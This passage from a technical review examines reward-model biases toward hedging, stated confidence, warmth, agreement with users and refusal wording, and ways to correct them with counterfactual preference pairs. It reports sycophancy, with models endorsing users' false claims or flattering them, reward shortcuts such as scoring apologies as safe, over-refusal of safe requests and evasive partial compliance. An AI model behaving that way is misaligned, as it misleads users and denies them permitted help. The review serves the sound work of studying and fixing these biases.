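Fein and colleagues then removed the internal direction that separates hedged answers from direct ones, as they had done for length. The two figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model now usually favoured the direct version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it had not. The model evidently had some information about which answers were doubtful, but its general bias against hedging had hidden it. Most of the other results followed the same pattern.

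The edit almost eliminated the average accuracy penalty in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. But even after the edit, hedged wrong answers beat direct wrong ones only 44% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Removing the bias therefore produces only part of the desired ranking. Training on pairs with an answer key is a plausible way to get closer to the full ranking, but Fein and colleagues didn't test this because they edited the models without retraining them.

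They also used a single hedge on very short answers. A paragraph that hedges one claim and states the others firmly is a harder case, and probably a more common one in chat.

### Stated confidence levels

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour high stated confidence. They first compared language models before and after preference training, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. The ratings were spread across the scale before the training and mostly near the top afterwards.

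To find the cause, Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response. When the chosen response had a low score and the rejected one a high score, the models picked the rejected response much more often than without the scores.

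Leng and colleagues corrected this with counterfactual pairs, which prefer the high-confidence copy of each chosen response and the low-confidence copy of each rejected response. Because the method uses the preference label instead of an answer key, it can be applied to any preference dataset. But a rejected response may be entirely correct, in which case its pair trains the reward model to penalize justified confidence. Leng and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only examples with a large difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses.

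They then used the corrected reward model to train policies. One of their measures was expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On common-sense questions answered without written reasoning, a policy based on Llama3-8B had an error of 22.2 points when trained with the ordinary reward model and 12.1 points when trained with the corrected one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 77.5% and 77.1%.

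A policy can reduce this error by stating lower confidence everywhere, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A second measure tests for this by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. With the correction, this rose from 51% to 56%, but the model had scored 59% before reinforcement learning. On these questions, the correction mostly lowered the policy's stated confidence and did little to help users identify the wrong answers.

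Fein and colleagues examined this link between confidence and correctness in reward models. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to that answer and recorded which suffix scored best. A well-calibrated reward model would give the highest score to high confidence on the questions it gets right and to lower confidence on the others, so correctness and the best-scoring confidence level would be highly correlated. The table shows the correlations before and after the researchers removed half or all of the internal signal for stated confidence.

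| Reward model | Unedited | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Fully removing the response to stated confidence more than doubled the correlation for the two Qwen-based models but cut it by over 60% for the two Llama-based models. In the Llama-based models, that response contained useful information along with the bias. This is direct evidence against training every reward model to ignore confidence. A developer who adds confidence pairs should measure this correlation after each batch and stop adding them if it falls.

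### Why human votes are a poor standard here

For assertive wording, the human majority that an audit uses as its standard may have the same bias as the reward model.

Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 answers from five language models. They told the models to be assertive, cautious, complex or simple, or gave no such instruction. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, checking claims on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

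| Instruction to the language model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' subset contains only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% may be chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is far too large to be chance, since crowdworkers reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found.

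Other parts of the study suggest that raters let their general impression of a response influence their judgement of its facts. Crowdworkers marked a response as less factual when Hosking and colleagues showed it with a prompt it wasn't written for, although its claims were no less true. Factual errors also lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals did.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This doesn't show that assertive wording caused the higher ratings, since good answers may sound more assured. Either way, a reward model can learn to use assertive wording as a shortcut for judging quality.

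An audit based on such votes could approve a reward model that shares the voters' bias, so the developer should check the reward model against the answer key on questions that have one. Votes can still help decide how much hedging people want, if the voters know whether the answer is right. A voter who knows that "Sydney" is wrong can judge which version would have been better to receive. The shares of votes for right and wrong answers would give the developer values for a and b.

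### Whether warmth is only a matter of style

Warmth looks like a better candidate for ordinary style augmentation, because a friendly sentence can precede any answer without changing it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether training models for warmth affects their accuracy.

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* took real conversations between people and chatbots and produced a warmer version of each chatbot response. It then fine-tuned five language models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm versions. The rewriting instructions required the rewriter to preserve all factual details, keep additions short and avoid emojis and new formatting. But they also asked for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating" the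 user's feelings.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They also added statements about the user's feelings or beliefs to some questions. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong.

| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added statement | 7.4 |
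| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states an incorrect belief | 11.0 |
| User states an incorrect belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives another example. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, a warm model calls coughing "an interesting response", while most models would call the claim a hoax.

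Several checks suggest that warmth caused the additional errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations. Depending on the model and test, errors rose by at most 3 points or fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning on a new style doesn't damage accuracy in general. The warm and cold rewrites may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

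The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and didn't test a reward model, so it doesn't show that a reward model's bonus for warmth would cause the same errors. It still gives developers reason to be concerned about such a bonus, because a policy that learns to sound warmer may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction go together in the human writing that language models learn from.

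It also shows the limits of checking rewrites one by one. The instructions kept the facts intact in every training example, yet the trained models made more factual errors. A developer who varies warmth should test the trained policy as well as the reward model. The tests should include questions from users who are sad or mistaken, because the standard benchmarks would have missed most of the increase in errors.

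Training a reward model to dislike warmth would be an overcorrection, since a response can be kind and still correct the user. It is safer to include both pairs where the warm answer is right and pairs where it is wrong, and to label the right answer as better in each. When both answers are right, the developer can label them in proportion to human votes, counted separately for emotional and factual requests. These votes are more trustworthy than votes on hedging because voters only have to decide which tone they prefer.

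### Politeness and formality

None of the four published lists compared earlier includes warmth, politeness or formality. The nearest entry is "sentiment" in JudgeBiasBench, but Liu, Miao and colleagues report only an average over the benchmark's seven superficial attributes, which can't show how reward models respond to tone.

The preferences for polished wording and jargon described earlier are only indirect evidence about formality, because jargon and formality are different attributes. "We anticipate a delay" is formal but contains no technical terms, while "the build's borked, check the linker flags" is informal and uses jargon. To test formality, a developer should keep the technical terms fixed and change only contractions, slang and everyday words.

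Politeness also needs its own pairs, made by adding or removing thanks, apologies and courteous phrases. An apology may be useful after a mistake but is padding at the start of every answer. The published lists offer little guidance on tone, so a developer should add politeness or formality to the augmentation set only if an audit shows that the preferences of the reward model in use differ clearly from those of the intended readers.

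## Agreement with the user and the wording of refusals

Agreement and refusals each combine a way of writing with a decision, so their style is more closely tied to content than warmth is. Warmth can change an answer by accident, when a model that has learned to sound kind also avoids contradicting people. A response that agrees with the user may only sound friendly, or it may accept a false claim. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" contains both an apology, which is a matter of wording, and a decision to refuse. Developers can vary the wording freely, but the right decision depends on the facts or the request.

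### Praise, mirrored phrasing and endorsement

In published lists, "sycophancy" covers at least three attributes. Suppose a user is preparing a talk on the idea that people use only 10% of their brains and asks what to include. A plain answer is "People use all of their brain, so the talk should correct that figure."

| Attribute | Rewrite | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "What a great topic! People use all of their brain, so the talk should correct that figure." | No |
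| Mirrored phrasing | "For your talk on how much of our brains we use: people use all of their brain, so the talk should correct that figure." | No |
| Endorsement | "Most of the brain does sit idle, so open the talk with that figure." | Yes |

A developer can treat praise and mirrored phrasing like other style attributes and label the pairs by what readers prefer. When the pairs vary whether the response endorses a user's wrong answer, the label has to come from an answer key, because the endorsement replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

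Praise also becomes content when the user asks for an opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The feedback was more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it. In such requests, "this is a strong argument" is the answer, so pairs that vary praise should come from requests for information instead.

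Mirroring a user's phrasing can also endorse a false claim. In another of their tests, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work, although they could identify the real author when asked. A mirrored phrase should repeat the user's topic but not a false claim about it.

### How far preference data rewards agreement

In the best-known account of where sycophancy comes from, Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful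 responses were also more likely to be preferred.

They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still won 45% of the time.

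Both corrections reach the same verdict, so the 95% figure must partly reflect a preference for explanation or length. The agreeing responses also had a persuasive advantage because Sharma and colleagues used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 samples. The test shows that a well-written false response can beat a truthful one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

Two papers from November 2026 weaken the case for blaming preference data for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examines three preference datasets and finds that preferred responses are somewhat more validating on average, but that ties are common and the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that preference training plays only a secondary role in sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had themselves found some sycophancy before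 reinforcement learning began. They also found that selecting the best of N samples with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured.

If this is right, correcting the reward model will remove only part of a policy's sycophancy, and a general penalty on agreement will also remove agreement that people have good reason to prefer. This fits the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their reward models already chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people did, and training them against agreement made them more miscalibrated.

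### When the user suggests an answer

Fein and colleagues tested endorsement separately from praise and tone. They took questions with an answer key and added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, such as "I think the answer is 12." For each reward model, they kept only the questions where it scored the right option highest without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model favoured the user's answer once the suggestion was added.

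| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, a model would never abandon a right answer because the user suggested a wrong one, and would always accept a right suggestion. Even the best model abandoned a right answer this way in almost a quarter of cases. The Allen Institute's model did so more than half the time and almost never rejected a right suggestion, which points to a large bonus for agreement whether or not the user is right.

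DeBERTa chose the right option on all of these questions when the user made no suggestion, but it kept that choice only 60% of the time when the user suggested the same option. The added sentence seems to disturb its scores whatever the suggestion is, so some of its 63% is probably due to instability rather than a preference for agreement.

### Why removing the preference for agreement is costly

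Fein and colleagues then removed the internal direction for agreement with the user's suggestion, using the same linear correction that had worked for length and hedging.

They measured how often a wrong suggestion overturned a right choice, and how often a right suggestion repaired a wrong one, both before and after the correction. The second measure therefore uses the questions that the previous table leaves out. The figures are simple averages over the four question sets.

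| Reward model | Wrong suggestion overturns a right choice | Right suggestion repairs a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |

In every model, the useful effect fell by more percentage points than the harmful one. The Allen Institute's model lost most of its ability to benefit from correct suggestions and became barely better at resisting wrong ones. On school mathematics, it got worse in both respects. Wrong suggestions overturned 88.7% of its correct choices, up from 75.6%, and correct suggestions fixed 27.6% of its wrong choices, down from 96.3%.

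The two columns cover different questions, so a developer can't simply subtract one change from the other. A reward model that answers most questions correctly has many right choices to protect and few wrong ones to repair. If we count only these two effects and assume that right and wrong suggestions are equally common, the correction would help Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B overall as long as the model answered more than about 70% of questions correctly on its own. The threshold for the Allen Institute's model would be about 97%.

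Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction inside the model with signals that are useful for judging answers. This is plausible because a user's suggestion is evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The reward model's other information gives A a probability p of being right. The user suggests B, and users are right with probability q. If the two sources make independent errors, then

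odds that A is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q.

Let q be 0.7. If p is 0.9, the odds are still almost 4 to 1 in favour of A, and the reward model should still rank A higher. If p is 0.6, the odds fall to 0.64 to 1, so B is the better choice. In Bradley-Terry terms, the suggestion is worth ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Giving agreement a larger bonus, or none, is a bias. The right size varies by topic, since people are usually more reliable about their own work than about popular misconceptions.

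### Changing the question and keeping the answers

As with hedging, adding endorsement only to rejected responses would teach a fixed preference, in this case for contradicting the user. It makes more sense to vary the prompt. Suppose the question is whether Jupiter or Saturn is larger, and the two responses are "Jupiter" and "Saturn". The developer makes one copy in which the user suggests Jupiter and another in which the user suggests Saturn. "Jupiter" is the preferred response in both. Across many such questions, the agreeing response is preferred half the time, so agreement alone doesn't predict which response is preferred. Both copies also use the same responses, so no rewriting model can add jargon, length or formatting by mistake.

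An equal split of right and wrong suggestions teaches the reward model to give suggestions no weight on questions it can't answer. If the developer wants suggestions to keep some weight on those questions, the share of right suggestions should match how often users are right. If that share is 70%, training would move the bonus for agreement on those questions towards 0.85 points. That bonus could spread to easier questions, so an audit should report results for right and wrong suggestions separately, as Fein and colleagues did. Their study doesn't show whether such pairs would avoid the drawbacks of the linear correction.

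Praise needs its own preference pairs. In some, a correction without praise should be preferred to a false endorsement with praise, and in others, a correction with praise should be preferred to a false endorsement without it. Many questions of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, have no reference answer. For these, the developer can still vary praise and mirrored phrasing but should not vary endorsement.

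### Whether to refuse and how to phrase it

Refusals divide similarly into whether to refuse, which depends on the request and the developer's safety policy, and how to refuse, which involves at least four attributes. Suppose a user blocked by a former partner asks for her new address, and the model refuses.

| Attribute | Example | What the user loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Courtesy |
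| Moralizing | "You should be ashamed of asking." | Nothing useful |
| Explanation | "Sharing her address could put her at risk." | The reason |
| Offered alternative | "If you need to send her legal papers, a lawyer can arrange it." | Practical help |

Apologies and moralizing are the better candidates for style augmentation, since a rewriter can delete them without changing the decision or the information. Explanations and alternatives add length and content that may be useful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, also includes softeners such as "I may not be able to do it", which are risky to vary because they can leave the user unsure whether the model has refused.

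Some measures of refusal combine the decision to refuse with the wording. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level severity scale whose top level includes both responses that refuse even safe related requests and responses that scold the user. A developer building pairs needs to score these faults separately, because rewording a response can remove the scolding, but answering the safe requests requires a different decision.

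### Apologies as a shortcut

*UNMASK* shows how closely the wording of a refusal can coincide with the decision to refuse in preference data. It uses a language model to propose simple text patterns, then tests whether each one predicts the preferred response. In the safety subset of RewardBench 2, the strongest pattern was a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information. Every response in the test sample that fitted this pattern was preferred, and the odds ratio (the odds of being preferred with the pattern divided by the odds without it) was 161. The exact figure means little, because a pattern without exceptions has an infinite odds ratio unless the analyst adjusts for the missing cases.

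Apologetic words alone, such as "sorry", had an odds ratio of 25.5, and 89% of the responses containing them were preferred. These figures imply that responses without such words were preferred about 24% of the time.

Apologies predict the winning response here because the right response to an unsafe request is usually a refusal, and refusals usually include an apology. A reward model trained on similar data could reduce its loss by rewarding "sorry", without learning to tell which requests are unsafe. It would also do well on the safety subset, so its score there wouldn't reveal the shortcut. But *UNMASK* didn't test any reward models on these patterns, and in its experiments with two text classifiers, one pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either classifier's predictions.

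More direct evidence comes from AI judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of existing responses and left the rest unchanged. For example, a list of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory became an apology followed by the same tweets. They asked 11 judges which version was safer, or whether they were equally safe. The table shows wins for the apologetic version minus wins for the original, as a percentage of comparisons.

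| Judge | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 |
| GPT-4o | +83 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 |
| Mistral Large | +39 |
| Command R Plus | −2 |
| Command R | −49 |

The effect was much smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. In these comparisons, adding the apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Ending a response with an offer of further help had little effect, so the apology deserves attention first. Judges that agreed more with human safety ratings weren't reliably less affected by the apology.

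These judges are now old, and none is a reward model trained on preference pairs. The added sentence also includes a claim of refusal, so the test doesn't separate the effect of regret from that of refusal. A developer could repeat the test on a current reward model with a sentence that only expresses regret.

### A written standard for refusals

Developers need to decide what a good refusal looks like before they can label pairs that differ in wording. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, published an example of such a standard from OpenAI. It has three types of response:

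- A hard refusal gives a brief apology and states that the model can't comply, without unnecessary words.
- A soft refusal is more specific to the situation. When a user asks about methods of self-harm, it acknowledges the user's emotional state and still declines.
- Compliance answers the request and doesn't refuse or judge the user.

The standard turns these descriptions into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or criticizes the user's values, and a language model checks each one. The model needs to be capable, since the largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy and the smallest averaged 43.8%.

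For each request that called for a hard refusal, Mu and colleagues generated one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgmental language, and one response with the forbidden content. They ranked the four responses and used the rankings to set the weights of a small scoring formula, whose output they added to an ordinary reward model's score during reinforcement learning. The same responses would also make useful preference pairs, because they rank a rude refusal below a polite one but above a harmful answer.

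Their comparison with human preference data shows what happens when such pairs are unbalanced. The first policy trained on the human data refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data had too few examples where refusing a safe request was ranked low. After they repaired the data, the policy still refused about 15% of safe requests in a human evaluation, compared with 3% for the policy trained with the rules. The policy trained on human data produced no forbidden content, while the rule-based policy did so in 2.7% of cases.

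Users' votes can inform the standard for how refusals are worded but shouldn't settle whether to refuse. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate responses to ambiguous requests while imagining either a harmless or a malicious motive. Participants reacted best to full compliance, even when the imagined motive was malicious. They liked bare refusals least and rated refusals with explanations higher, particularly for transparency.

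Participants liked "partial compliance" best of the refusals, but the reward models in the study often scored it lowest. This type of refusal gives deliberately vague or incomplete information without any mention that something is being withheld. Training a reward model to favour it would therefore change the content of responses as well as their style, and could teach the policy to be evasive.

### Four responses that separate decision from wording

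A developer can separate apology from refusal by writing four responses to each request: a plain refusal, an apologetic refusal, a plain answer and an apologetic answer. The apologetic answer should express regret without claiming to refuse, for example by beginning "I'm sorry you're having trouble with this."

The unsafe case here is the request for a former partner's address. The safe one is "How can I kill a Python process?", which comes from XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for needless refusals. Suppose the reward model favours the right decision in both cases but also adds 1.2 points for any apology.

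| Response | Score on the unsafe request | Score on the safe request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Apologetic refusal | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Plain answer | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Apologetic answer | 1.4 | 2.7 |

An ordinary safety pair compares an apologetic refusal with a plain answer. On the unsafe request, the refusal scores 2.0 points higher, so the reward model gives the right choice a probability of 88% and appears to work well. But 1.2 of those points come from the apology. If the harmful answer contains the apology instead, it scores 1.4 and the plain refusal scores 1.0, and the probability of the right choice falls to 40%. On the safe request, the same bonus lifts the apologetic refusal above the plain answer, so one shortcut can cause both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

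The four responses produce these training pairs:

| Pair | Winner on an unsafe request | Winner on a safe request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal and apologetic answer | Refusal | Answer |
| Apologetic refusal and plain answer | Refusal | Answer |
| Plain refusal and apologetic refusal | Whichever the safety policy specifies | Leave out |
| Plain answer and apologetic answer | Leave out | Whichever readers prefer, in proportion |

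If the developer uses the first two kinds of pair equally often, the apologetic response wins half of them, so an apology no longer predicts the winner. Using equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests does the same for refusal. The reward model then has to use the request itself, which it would not learn to do from unbalanced human data like that of Mu and colleagues. The third kind of pair determines how strongly the reward model favors an apology within a refusal, and its labels may differ by topic. Under the OpenAI standard, for instance, a cold refusal should lose when a user mentions self-harm.

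The same design works for moralizing, with a scolding sentence in place of the apology. When the added text is an explanation or an alternative, the developer should first decide whether it is useful and label the pair accordingly.

A limited search found no published augmentation set that varies the wording of refusals in reward-model pairs without changing the decision to refuse, though one may exist. The closest work found, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), compares safety training on responses that contain a refusal statement, a rationale or both, but it trains language models on example responses rather than preference pairs. Developers who want to vary refusal wording will probably have to build and test their own pairs.

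## Turning audit results into the final set

Each attribute in the augmentation set costs rewrites and can make the reward model worse. A developer can decide whether to include one by asking four questions:

1. Does the reward model's score change when the attribute changes?
2. Is the change larger than human preferences, or an answer key, would justify?
3. Can a rewrite vary the attribute without changing the quality of the answer?
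4. Will a policy be able to exploit the reward model's preference?

The rule is a synthesis. Each question rests mainly on a different study, and none of these studies proposed or tested all four together.

| Question | Main support | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score change? | Liu, Miao and colleagues | The most influential attributes differ between reward models and between datasets |
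| More than is justified? | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Correcting attributes that reward models did not overvalue slightly reduced agreement with people |
| Can quality stay the same? | Fein and colleagues | Removing a preference for agreement also removed useful information |
| Can a policy exploit it? | Lamparth and colleagues | A correction can look successful in an audit and fail when the reward model selects answers |

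### Answering the four questions

A reward model can have a skew rate near 50%, like the 47.5% for jargon in the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, whether adding the attribute barely changes its scores or raises half of them by two points and lowers the other half by two. The average absolute difference between scores with and without the attribute distinguishes these cases. If that difference is tiny compared with the usual gap between two answers to the same prompt, the developer can drop the attribute.

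Most attributes should be judged against the human skew rate, and the 95% interval around the difference from that rate should exclude zero. Hedging, stated confidence and endorsement of a user's claim should be judged against an answer key instead.

It is harder to predict whether a rewrite will preserve quality. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a correction might lower the true quality of a policy's answers. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or the attribute may carry real information about quality, in which case weakening the correction usually won't solve the problem. They recommend trying several strengths to find out which reason applies. With augmentation, a developer could do this by training copies of the reward model on 100, 250 and 500 pairs and comparing the results.

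The results for stated confidence show why it matters how much of a signal is subtracted. For Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence level and correctness was best, at 0.39, when Fein and colleagues fully removed the confidence signal. It fell to 0.01 when they subtracted one and a half times the signal.

Exploitation depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose one answer in a thousand has triple spaces between words. Best-of-16 selection can raise that share to 1.6% at most. With a reward bonus of 0.5 points and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy under reinforcement learning would use triple spaces in about 13% of answers, although real training might sample them too rarely to reinforce them. If the policy barely uses an attribute, correcting the reward model's bias toward it may change the scores without changing what the policy writes, which Lamparth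 and colleagues call a silent outcome.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two policies with the same reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their answers to 100 new prompts. The share of unnecessarily verbose answers rose from 53% to 74% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 66% to 70% for Llama-3.2-3B, which could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B's average quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, so most of the extra words brought no visible benefit.

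A developer can check for this problem before training a policy by sampling, say, 64 answers to each prompt from the intended policy and comparing how often the attribute appears in the highest-scoring answers and in the full sample.

The audit has to compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B went from mildly favouring longer answers to a prompt (0.07) to favouring shorter ones (−0.14). Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correction had not removed the length bias that affects it.

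### Checking the rule against five trained attributes

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their four reward models separately against each of the five attributes they had audited, then rescored the audit pairs. The table shows the average changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Attribute | Model skew minus human skew, before | Change in model skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
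| Structure | About 0 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below 0 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Length | +26.4 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | +26.6 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.1 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | Well above 0 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.8 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Miscalibration fell for the three attributes the models had overvalued and rose for the other two, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. This is the pattern we would expect from the second question. But only the improvements for jargon and vagueness have intervals that exclude zero, so the two increases could be due to chance. The published intervals are probably wider than necessary, because they treat the scores before and after training as separate samples even though both come from the same pairs.

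Because the human votes stayed the same, the changes in skew and miscalibration together show how much training changed each kind of disagreement over individual choices, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Only the model prefers more of it | Only people prefer more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −2.7 | +7.4 |
| Sycophancy | −2.1 | +5.9 |
| Length | −9.3 | +5.9 |
| Jargon | −21.5 | +4.4 |
| Vagueness | −26.3 | +3.5 |

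Every run created some new errors by making the reward model reject versions that people liked. The runs for jargon and vagueness still removed far more errors than they created, while the runs for structure and sycophancy increased the total number of errors.

Length and jargon started with almost the same gap in skew, yet miscalibration fell five times as much for jargon, so the size of the gap doesn't predict how much training will help. One possible reason is noisier votes on length, since the three voters were unanimous on only 14 of 89 length pairs, compared with about 29 of 91 jargon pairs. Another is the rewriting instruction for length, which left GPT-4o free to add facts as well as padding. The researchers also cut training examples off at 512 tokens, so the reward model never saw padding beyond that point.

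Vagueness complicates the third question. A vague rewrite replaces details with general statements, which clearly changes the quality of the answer, yet the vagueness run was the most successful. This is probably because vagueness nearly always makes an answer to a precise research question worse, so labelling the vague version as the loser is correct. Hedging and agreement, however, can make an answer better or worse. If a rewrite changes quality, the developer should therefore check whether the change always goes in the same direction. A fixed label is safe if it does; otherwise, each pair needs its own label from an answer key.

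These results fit the rule but are not an independent test of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection of attributes that the models had not overvalued, and the second question is based on that explanation. An independent test would require predicting the outcome for new attributes before training on them.

### How many pairs, and what else to include

The runs used fairly small training sets.

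| Run | Counterfactual pairs | Ordinary examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | None |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | None |
| Structure | 750 | 250 |
| Jargon | 750 | 250 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | None |
| Length, jargon and vagueness pooled | 1,500 (500 each) | None |

Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled the ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, matching how often the attribute occurred in the original training data. They did this to limit distribution shift, in which new training data differs so much from ordinary data that the model gets worse at ordinary comparisons. If lists lose in every new pair, for instance, the reward model is never trained on a case where a list helps.

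For structure, 250 ordinary examples were too few to restore the balance. Even if each of the 250 had a list in exactly one response, and the list won at the 65.5% rate found in the original data, lists would have won only 164 of the 1,000 pairs (16%), although people in the audit preferred the structured version in about nine cases out of ten. The reward models' skew fell by only 10 points, probably because the models could also fit many of the new labels using the better content of the chosen response.

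He and colleagues got their debiasing gains from a more cautious mixture of equal numbers of targeted and ordinary pairs, with 528 to 811 of each per reward model. Neither team compared different proportions, so the best proportion is unknown.

The reward model also learns what to reward from ordinary pairs. Srivastava and colleagues vary quality directly by having a language model improve a rejected answer or damage a chosen one, changing a quality attribute while trying to keep everything else constant. Some of these pairs would be useful in a set that otherwise mostly teaches the reward model what to penalize.

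A developer could start with about 100 to 250 counterfactual pairs per attribute and as many ordinary pairs, then add more in batches until the reward model's skew on fresh audit pairs falls within the interval around the human rate. The 750 jargon pairs brought the jargon skew to about 21.7%, close to the human rate of 20.9%, so more would probably have overcorrected. The 1,000 length pairs left the length skew at about 45%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%.

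Anyone repeating the length run will also need a clearer definition of a long response. The published method selects pairs in which neither response shows the attribute, but it labels the longer response in every pair as showing it. Taken literally, this rule would allow only pairs of equal length. Defining a long response as one above a fixed length, such as 300 words, would solve this.

### One attribute at a time or several together

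Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on the pooled pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. Each rewrite still changed only one attribute. The table compares the pooled run with the separate runs. The skew rates after the separate runs are the starting rates minus the published changes.

| Attribute | Skew before | After its own run | After the pooled run | Human skew |
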